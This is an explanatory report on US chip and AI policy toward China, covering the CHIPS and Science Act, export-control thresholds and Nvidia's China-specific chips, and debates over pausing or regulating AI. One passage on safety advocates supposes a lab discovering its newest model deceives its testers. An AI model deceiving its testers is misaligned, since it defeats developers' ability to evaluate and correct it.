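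On June 30, 2022, Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to block the chips bill if Democrats also pursued a climate, health and tax package, which they could pass without Republican votes. The threat seemed moot after Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote they needed, rejected most of that package. The Senate passed a slimmer chips bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, on July 27. Hours later, Manchin and Schumer announced a deal on a climate package. House Republican leaders, who had not planned to pressure their members on the chips bill, then told them to vote against it. The House still passed the bill on July 28, and President Biden signed it on August 9.

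| Vote | Democrats and independents | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, competition bill, June 2021 | 49–1 | 19–31 | 68–32 |
| Senate, CHIPS and Science Act, July 2022 | 47–1 | 17–32 | 64–33 |
| House, CHIPS and Science Act, July 2022 | 219–0 | 24–187 | 243–187 |

One House Democrat, Sara Jacobs of California, voted "present" because her grandfather had founded the chip company Qualcomm.

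### What the law does

The act is really two laws. The chips part spends money directly, and the science part mostly sets goals for later Congresses. The main amounts are:

- Manufacturing: $39 billion in grants and other aid for companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States. The Commerce Department may use up to $6 billion of this to support loans.
- Tax credit: 25 percent of what a company invests in a plant that makes chips or chipmaking equipment, if construction starts by the end of 2026.
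- Chip research: $11 billion through the Commerce Department and $2 billion through the Pentagon.
- Wireless networks: $1.5 billion to develop alternatives to Huawei's equipment.
- General science: roughly $200 billion over ten years, including $81 billion for the NSF.

The science figure is an authorization, which caps spending but doesn't provide the money. Actual budgets soon fell short. Congress had authorized about $15.6 billion for the NSF for 2024 but gave it about $9 billion.

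A company that takes a grant must also accept a ten-year limit on expanding in China. Under rules that the Commerce Department finalized in September 2023, it may not raise the capacity of an advanced Chinese plant by more than 5 percent, or of a plant for older chips by more than 10 percent. It may build a new plant for older chips if that plant mainly serves the Chinese market. Companies such as Samsung and TSMC can keep the plants they already have in China. Commerce can demand the whole grant back from a company that breaks the rules.

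### Who voted no

Bernie Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to oppose the bill in either Senate vote. He supported making more chips in America but called the bill a "blank check" to profitable companies. In the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), he puts its cost at $76 billion, including the expected cost of the tax credit. He said chip companies had spent nearly $250 billion in a decade buying back their own stock. Sanders offered an amendment that would have required them to give the government a share of their profits, through stock or rights to buy it, and to stay neutral when workers organized unions. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat managing the bill, blocked the amendment.

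Fiscal conservatives shared Sanders's dislike of subsidies but not his remedies. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, called the bill "corporate welfare," and budget forecasters expected it to add $79 billion to the national debt over ten years. Sen. Ted Cruz had a narrower objection. In *Sen. Cruz Issues Statement on CHIPS-Plus Vote*, he endorses the tax credit, which a company gets only after investing in the United States, but rejects the grants as an invitation to cronyism.

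More surprisingly, many of the leading China hawks voted against the CHIPS and Science Act. Marco Rubio of Florida supported subsidies because Chinese companies received them too, but he said corporate interests had stripped out safeguards against Chinese theft of the technology. Mike Gallagher, soon to chair the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained in a statement carried by WisPolitics that the science part spread money among interest groups "largely divorced" from the competition with China. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton and Tim Scott, who opened the 2026 hearing on Nvidia by talking of a race, also voted no in the Senate. John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, the three chairmen who pursued Nvidia in 2026, voted no in the House.

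### How the China argument joined them

The bill's supporters had different aims, but the China argument helped them all. Democrats who favored industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) needed Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans concerned about defense needed a reason to back subsidies that their party had long opposed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center at Utah State University, argues that presenting the bill as a way to counter China made a bipartisan coalition for big spending possible. The Belfer Center at Harvard also credits Donald Trump, whose economic nationalism had changed what many Republican voters wanted. Stewart McClure had used the same method for the education act of 1958.

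The bill could also bring factories to lawmakers' districts and research money to their universities. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, appealed to both national security and local interests in one speech. He said no competition mattered more than the one with China for technological supremacy, and he quoted three former Trump officials who supported the bill. He also pointed out that 25 mostly rural states, including Mississippi, would get 20 percent of the NSF's research money, up from 13 percent.

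AI itself was a small part of the argument, and the vote came four months before ChatGPT was released. Young warned that Beijing was "planning on winning the AI race," but he and Cantwell talked more about cars. Young told the Senate that General Motors had twice stopped work at its Fort Wayne plant that year for lack of chips, and Cantwell said shortages had cost the economy $240 billion in 2021.

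Some supporters made loose claims. Michael McCaul, who had led the Republicans' China Task Force, told reporters that Taiwan had 90 percent of the world's chip manufacturing, a figure that applies only to the most advanced chips. He and Young also argued that the bill must be good because the Chinese Communist Party was lobbying against it, but Beijing might have opposed a bill full of hostile language regardless of its effect on American chipmaking.

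### Results by 2026

The Commerce Department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, two years after the law passed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), by the end of January 2025 the department had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. Companies receive the money in stages as they meet construction targets. Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements but had no final award as of June 2026.

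TSMC's first Arizona plant began large-scale production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia displayed the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. Other projects fell behind. TSMC and Samsung postponed production at plants in Arizona and Texas while they waited for federal money, and TSMC also had trouble finding skilled workers. Intel originally planned to open its Ohio plant in 2025, but after repeated delays it now expects to open it in 2030 or 2031.

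Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen's *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025) estimates the law's effect on jobs by comparing counties that already had chip plants with other counties that had high-tech employers. The economists credit the law with about 15,000 to 21,000 jobs in the chip industry and another 28,000 to 34,000 among suppliers and builders. The industry's trade association had forecast 42,000 new chip industry jobs. Hiring rose when the Senate took up the first bill in the spring of 2021, and the economists conclude that companies were already counting on the money. But the chip shortage was at its height then, and chipmakers would probably have hired anyway. The total is about one job for every million dollars that Congress provided. That would be very poor value for a jobs program, but a security law should be judged by other measures, such as how many advanced chips the country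 could still make if it lost access to Taiwan.

In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to "get rid of" the act and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. He argued that tariffs would bring factories home more cheaply. Congress did not repeal the act. In July the Republican majority raised the tax credit to 35 percent with no Democratic votes.

The administration renegotiated the grants instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly canceled or cut.

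Intel had been promised the largest grant, and in August 2025 it gave the government 9.9 percent of the company in return for $8.9 billion in federal money, most of which it had already been awarded. The deal also freed Intel from the construction targets attached to its main grant, so the government lost some of its power to make Intel build plants. In exchange, the government gained a share of any profits and the right to buy more stock cheaply if Intel sold control of its manufacturing business. Sanders supported the deal, which resembled the one he had asked for in 2022.

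Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the government's stake, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Court papers suggest that Commerce officials gave Intel little choice. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, according to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). The government has done well financially so far. Its 433 million shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026).

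The newest awards are smaller, and many are more directly related to AI. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced plans to give seven companies $874 million, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to move data between chips with light. Cytera (2026) welcomes this in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* as a shift from copying Taiwan's factories toward fixing bottlenecks in AI computing. In October four more companies won up to $389 million for work on power chips and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). The law's last annual installment of manufacturing funds came in the fiscal year that ended in September, and a project must break ground by December 31 to qualify for the tax credit.

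### China or local investment?

Ohio offers the best evidence that members supported the bill because of the factories it would bring. Intel had announced a $20 billion project there in January 2022, and eight of the state's 12 House Republicans voted for the bill, compared with only 16 of the other 199 House Republicans. David Joyce of Ohio cited both national security and the "huge development" in his state in The Hill's *Why two dozen in House GOP supported CHIPS despite last-minute whip*.

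Some legislators from other states with a chip industry voted against the act. All four of Arizona's House Republicans voted no, although TSMC and Intel were building large plants there. So did both senators from Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and John Carter, the Texas Republican whose district included Samsung's new plant. Sanders voted no although GlobalFoundries had a plant in Vermont. Party loyalty probably explains some of the Republican opposition. Eleven of the 24 House Republicans who defied their leaders by voting yes were retiring or lost a primary that year, so those leaders had little influence over them.

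House Republicans could also oppose the bill and still get the factories, because Democrats had enough votes to pass it alone. Axios (2024) reported that by 2024 some who had voted against the act were praising the money it brought to their states. The Senate vote is better evidence of Republicans' motives, because Democrats could supply only 47 of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster and at least 13 Republicans had to help. The 17 who did included senators from Ohio, Texas and Indiana, which expected new plants, and others from Kansas, Louisiana and Nebraska, which had little chipmaking to protect. China or the chip shortage is a more likely motive for the second group than a local factory.

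Officials gave about 59 percent of the manufacturing grants to the most advanced processors and another 20 percent to the most advanced memory, which is roughly what a China strategist would choose. Geography influenced the research money much more, through a quota for rural states and a plan for technology hubs in places like Buffalo and Indianapolis. Gallagher's complaint was therefore fair about the research funding but much less so about the chip grants.

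Members' own explanations are a poor guide to why they voted as they did. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* examined a vote on solar-panel tariffs. Republicans who broke with their party cited local solar businesses, but the strength of solar developers in a district did not correlate significantly with its member's vote. A similar test of the chips vote would compare each member's local chip jobs and announced plants with that member's record on other China bills, allowing for party and retirement. The most useful cases would be hawks whose states or districts had no factory to gain. Cotton, Hawley and Gallagher fit that description fairly well, and all three voted no.

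## 2022–2025: chip export controls and the first alliance with safety advocates

In August 2022, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which paid companies to make chips in the United States. On October 7, his Commerce Department moved to stop China from buying the best AI chips or making its own. Hawks in the White House wanted these controls mainly to hold back China's military. Some AI safety advocates wanted them because chips looked like the one part of AI that governments could track. Both groups defended the controls for the next three years.

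### The hawks' reason

Three weeks before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was dropping what he described as Washington's longstanding "sliding scale" for sensitive technology, under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. The AI commission had still been asking for a two-generation lead in chipmaking in 2021.

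Sullivan also said that the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it particular goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives narrower official reasons for the controls, citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. But a government that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which to stop tightening controls, and the bureau tightened them every year until Biden left office.

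### October 2022: chips, tools and people

BIS began to require a license to send China any AI chip that matched or exceeded Nvidia's 2020 A100, and it planned to refuse most applications. BIS also required licenses for the tools Chinese plants need to make advanced processors and memory. It applied the chip limits to foreign factories that use American tools or software, as it had done with Huawei in 2020.

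The rule also required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to get a license before helping an advanced Chinese chip plant. One commenter warned that some would give up their citizenship, make their money in China and come home to retire. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had no authority over immigration but strongly discouraged anyone from trying this.

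Nvidia found a way around the chip limit almost at once. The 2022 rule required a license only for chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed the same and slowed the data exchange, which on the A100 fell from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. It sold the altered A100 to China as the A800, and the altered version of its newer H100 as the H800.

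The slower links did hurt, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at CSIS, cites Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results. But they could buy more chips to compensate, and BIS later admitted that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones.

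### October 2023: how the TPP test works

A year later BIS stopped counting the speed of the links, the feature that Nvidia had designed around, as CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, points out. Under the revised rule, the main measure is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Training a model consists mostly of such steps. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Chipmakers already count both in the speeds on their data sheets, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied.

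Multiplying by the bit length makes speeds for different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. According to NVIDIA (2022), the A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16, so its TPP is 4,992 either way. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

A chip's advertised speed can be higher than the speed BIS uses to calculate its TPP. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but the chip reaches that speed only on data with enough zeros to let it skip half the work. BIS ignores this shortcut and counts 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same.

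Exporting a data-center chip to China requires a license if the chip's total processing performance is 4,800 or more, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it will refuse the license. The A100 is 4 percent above this threshold, and the H100 has more than three times the threshold performance.

Nvidia could get around a limit on TPP alone by cutting the A100 design in half and selling two chips with a TPP of about 2,500 each. So the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure, performance density, to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips." Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92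 or more. The A100's density is about 6, so each half would still need one.

BIS also created a band of weaker data-center chips that companies could sell to China after giving notice and waiting 25 days for objections. A chip falls into this band in either of two cases:

- Its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600, and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

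Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just outside this band.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, so it would have fallen in the band only with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia avoided that by keeping the H100's large chip and leaving much of it idle. Nvidia would have had to give notice if it had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimeters. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* reports a test that found 78 working cores, compared with up to 132 in an H100. The reduction in cores alone would leave almost 60 percent of the H100's speed. The H20 has 15 percent, so Nvidia must have slowed the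 remaining cores too.

BIS probably could not have prevented this with a published numerical limit. Exporters need to know in advance whether a sale is legal, and chip designers can see whatever exporters are told.

The TPP test also leaves out memory. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20's memory can move 4 terabytes a second, 19 percent more than the H100's 3.35. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors chip controls, estimates that the H20 runs models about 20 percent faster than the H100. BIS had written a test for training just as running models was becoming more important, both for serving users and for improving the models.

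The 2023 rule also addressed Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. These companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, so BIS extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. It expected to approve applications for most of the other countries.

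### December 2024: memory and more tools

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Almost all of it came from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. The rule covered memory sold separately, which Huawei needed for its own AI chips, but not memory built into a processor such as the H20.

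The same package added 24 kinds of chipmaking tools and three kinds of software to the control list. BIS also added 140 organizations, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List, which generally bars them from receiving American goods without a license. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an attack on the controls, notes that these additions spanned China's whole chip supply chain.

Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close another gap. TSMC had violated the rules in 2023 and 2024 by making nearly three million processors for Huawei's AI chips after another company placed the orders. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless trusted companies vouched for it.

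### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, and then sorted countries into three tiers:

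- Close allies: 18 partners, including France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia and others would get none.
- Everyone else: each country had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-center companies could go beyond it, and small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count.

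BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), so a country could import many weak chips or fewer strong ones. The middle tier, which would face these limits, included Poland and Estonia, both NATO allies. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) quotes a European official who texted the outlet "W.T.F." after learning that the two countries were included.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would need a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. That is about what 30,000 H100s could perform in a little over three months at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. Companies based in the 18 allied countries were exempt for most destinations. BIS left out open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, since guarding those would achieve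 little.

The weights control was the part closest to what safety advocates wanted, because it treated a powerful model as dangerous in itself. But it regulated only where the weights could go, so an American laboratory could still train any model at home.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). This surprised some experts. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS had told Semafor that a full repeal was unlikely, and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had advised clients to start preparing. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 limits on sales to China stayed in force.

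### The safety advocates' reason

Safety advocates became interested in chips while looking for an ingredient of AI that governments could control. Developers need skilled people, data, algorithms and compute, which comes from chips. People can move, and data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A data center with enough chips to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC needs. A government with influence over these companies can find out who is able to train a dangerous model and deny them the chips to do it.

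This approach is called compute governance. Researchers such as Lennart Heim and Haydn Belfield designed it to cover all kinds of AI developers, including American ones. The Cairo Review traces it to writings by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark on the malicious use of AI. In this account, the original worry was misuse by anyone, and the focus narrowed to China only around 2021 and 2022.

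Safety advocates care about China partly because of a second argument, that a lead gives developers time to fix safety problems. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model deceives its testers. It will be tempted to release the model anyway if the nearest Chinese rival is two months behind, but with a two-year lead it can stop and fix the problem. Chip controls lengthen the lead, so they give American developers more time for such fixes.

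The weak point is that a lead over China helps only if American laboratories use the extra time for caution. They also race one another, and a longer lead over China doesn't change that. Hawks might not let a laboratory slow down either, since every month spent on caution shortens the lead they want to maximize. The alliance could avoid this disagreement as long as it only had to decide how to lengthen the lead.

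Export controls also conflict with another use of compute governance. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit AI training, inspectors could check compliance by counting chips, which would be easier if both countries bought them from the same few companies. But export controls push China toward suppliers whose chips Americans can't count or cut off.

### How the alliance worked

CSET was an early meeting place for security hawks and safety advocates. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and served on the AI commission, and he joined the White House in 2021. A large part of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much AI safety research. The Cairo Review credits former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department with driving the Biden administration's export controls and shaping Sullivan's views.

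That probably exaggerates their part in the decision to confront China. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China without help from safety advocates. The former CSET staff more likely influenced the choice of target. Earlier controls had mostly punished particular companies, whereas the 2022 rule restricted China's access to the computing power needed to train large models.

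Hawks led the push for export controls in Congress. Before the Diffusion Rule came out, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on the CCP urged the Commerce Department in a letter to go ahead with it. Krishnamoorthi told Semafor that Beijing wanted the best AI chips for its military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. He didn't mention loss of human control over AI, and didn't need to, because the same rule also served people worried about that.

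Anthropic was the most prominent supporter of the controls among AI companies. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2024 that democracies should limit autocracies' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and in March 2025 the company urged the White House to keep strict controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains commercially when they run short of chips. Its critics often quote Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen."

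The opponents were bipartisan too. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned Biden officials against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China. Cruz had used nearly the same phrase about ceding leadership in 2016. Cantwell's state is home to Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing power around the world. Nvidia also argued that the Diffusion Rule would weaken American competitiveness. Both sides claimed their approach would beat China, but they disagreed about whether to withhold chips or sell them to as many other countries as possible.

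### Do the controls bind?

The best evidence is the number of chips China can make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia and generously assumes that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, while Nvidia made 4.5 million much more powerful ones. On those figures, Huawei produced about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and that figure would fall to 2 percent in 2027. Even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by then, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

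China seems to have more trouble making enough chips than designing them. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,000, far more than the H20 and well over the limit of 4,800, though DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice it performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. But Huawei could not make nearly enough of them. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had to use an older production process because it could not buy EUV machines. The memory controls also limited production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had access to as many as 1.5 million processors in 2025 but enough high-bandwidth memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

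IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) forecasts that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The higher figure applies if developers can make good use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newest chips support and China's do not. The forecast was out of date almost immediately, because the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 in December 2025. By IFP's estimate, unlimited sales could shrink the American advantage to as little as 1.2 times.

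McGuire and IFP both support the controls, and their numbers depend on guesses about secret production. Chinese executives have less reason to flatter American policy, and they also describe a chip shortage. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A vice president in Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Executives might exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies from Beijing or looser rules from Washington, but Tencent's chief scientist made a similar complaint to a Chinese audience in January 2026.

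A shortage of chips doesn't prove that Chinese models are far behind. DeepSeek trained models nearly as good as the best American ones on chips that Nvidia had sold it legally before BIS tightened the rules. Chinese companies have also smuggled in chips and rented others abroad, neither of which appears in figures for Chinese chip production. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail, because AI progress no longer depends on hardware as much as the policy assumes.

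It is too early to judge the full effect of the controls. According to IFP, developers have used each recent generation of chips to train leading models for about four years, so chips China bought legally in 2023 could remain useful into 2027. The controls have clearly limited China's supply of compute, but so far they have slowed the progress of its models much less than the compute gap alone would suggest.

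### Did they speed up China's chip industry?

Critics reply that China will learn to make its own chips, and sooner than if it could still buy American ones. A member of Congress relayed a version of this argument in comments on the 2022 rule, warning that Chinese products would replace American ones.

Allen accepts half of this argument. In April 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, from American parts. Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point and invested heavily in self-reliance. By 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology, though no major American controls applied to YMTC yet. Fear of future controls was enough to prompt this work, which suggests that lifting the present ones would not persuade Chinese companies to stop.

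But Allen concludes that the difficulty of each technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do. China came to dominate solar cells and electric cars without American controls to provoke it, partly because foreign companies such as Tesla trained its suppliers. In chips, a 2024 review by the investment research firm Bernstein found that China would probably beat its targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

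His comparison is flawed because American officials chose to control the hardest technologies, in which China would probably have moved slowly anyway. The EUV case is more convincing because it shows how the control worked. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine by April 2018 and never received it, and as of late 2025 it was still making its best chips with a process that TSMC had introduced in 2018. A determined effort may yet produce a Chinese EUV machine, and if it does, the controls will be partly responsible. So far, the delay has helped the United States more than the extra motivation has helped China.

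### Did they spoil cooperation on safety?

The Cairo Review raises the objection that is more uncomfortable for safety advocates. It argues that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, and that American policy toward China has blocked progress on them. It also warns that if either government believed the other was close to AGI, it might attack the other's data centers, or China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

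Sullivan answers that rivals can still talk. On the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the Biden approach as "compete like hell" combined with intensive diplomacy to keep competition from turning into conflict.

Events partly support him. In November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules, China, the United States and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss those risks, though the Chinese delegation also protested against the controls. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The AI commission had recommended in 2021 that the United States seek such a promise.

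BIS announced the memory and equipment controls 16 days after the nuclear agreement. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. Export controls did not stop China from signing general statements about AI safety, but neither government had yet agreed to any limits on the models its companies were building.

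## 2023–2026: the argument that a pause or regulation lets China win

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in AI development. Its open letter, published on March 22, 2023, urged all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted a verifiable pause that covered "all key actors." Defense-minded critics responded as if only Americans would pause. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission, told the *Australian Financial Review* that a pause would simply benefit China. That May, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference that if the United States stopped, its adversaries would not.

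No laboratory paused, and by 2025 politicians were using the same argument against ordinary regulation. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). In May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government might have to pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes this line as part of the administration's turn against regulation. But Vance had not ruled out a pause, and wanted to know whether China would pause too.

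Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025. When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations." Sam Altman of OpenAI told the committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." In his 2023 Senate testimony, he had suggested federal licenses for powerful models.

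Congress took up a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that summer, and the ban's supporters made the same argument. The House had put the ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and Cruz was steering a version through the Senate. Advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that regulation by 50 states had "national security implications." On June 28 Cruz said that any Republican who voted to remove the ban would "give a massive gift to communist China," according to a Daily Caller interview that The Daily BS republished.

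Three days later the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had collapsed. Opposition was weaker than the tally suggests, because the ban's supporters had already lost and gained nothing by voting to keep it. Still, the China argument failed to win a majority in a Republican Senate, even though the White House, the Speaker and much of the industry backed it.

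Some Democrats make the argument too. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, responded to Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centers by writing that slowing innovation would ensure that "China writes the rules for the next century" (Liccardo, 2026, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*).

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

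- Delay: rules or a pause would slow American laboratories.
- No restraint: China would not slow down in return.
- A short lead: the United States is so little ahead that the delay would matter.
- The greater evil: a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the rules or the pause would avert.

Politicians seldom state all of these. In his remark about a gift, Cruz goes straight from a vote on state laws to surrender without estimating how much delay the laws would cause.

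### Delay

Regulation can delay a laboratory's products without slowing its research. If testers hold up a finished model for a month, customers wait a month, but researchers can keep training the next one. Research slows only if a rule stops training or takes away the people and chips that training needs.

The United States already has something close to a one-month testing rule. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for security risks for up to 30 days before launch, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily.

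A less predictable measure did more visible damage. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Gioino that the unpredictability did some harm, but that companies chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt. This evidence is about sales and doesn't show that anyone's research slowed down.

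Opponents of regulation usually point to Europe for evidence of its effect on research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee in May 2025 that Europe had "decimated" its digital industry with rules and that American legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony*). Most such bills never pass, though companies still have to track them. Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market than the United States, and its AI developers were already behind when the European Union's AI Act took effect in 2024. The comparison makes it plausible that heavy regulation accumulated over decades slows an industry, but it can't show how many months a testing requirement would delay AI development.

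### No restraint

China regulates AI, and it controls the public release of generative AI more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and their services must uphold "core socialist values." By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But the 2023 rules exempt systems that the public can't use, so a laboratory doesn't need permission to train a model of any size until it offers the model to the public.

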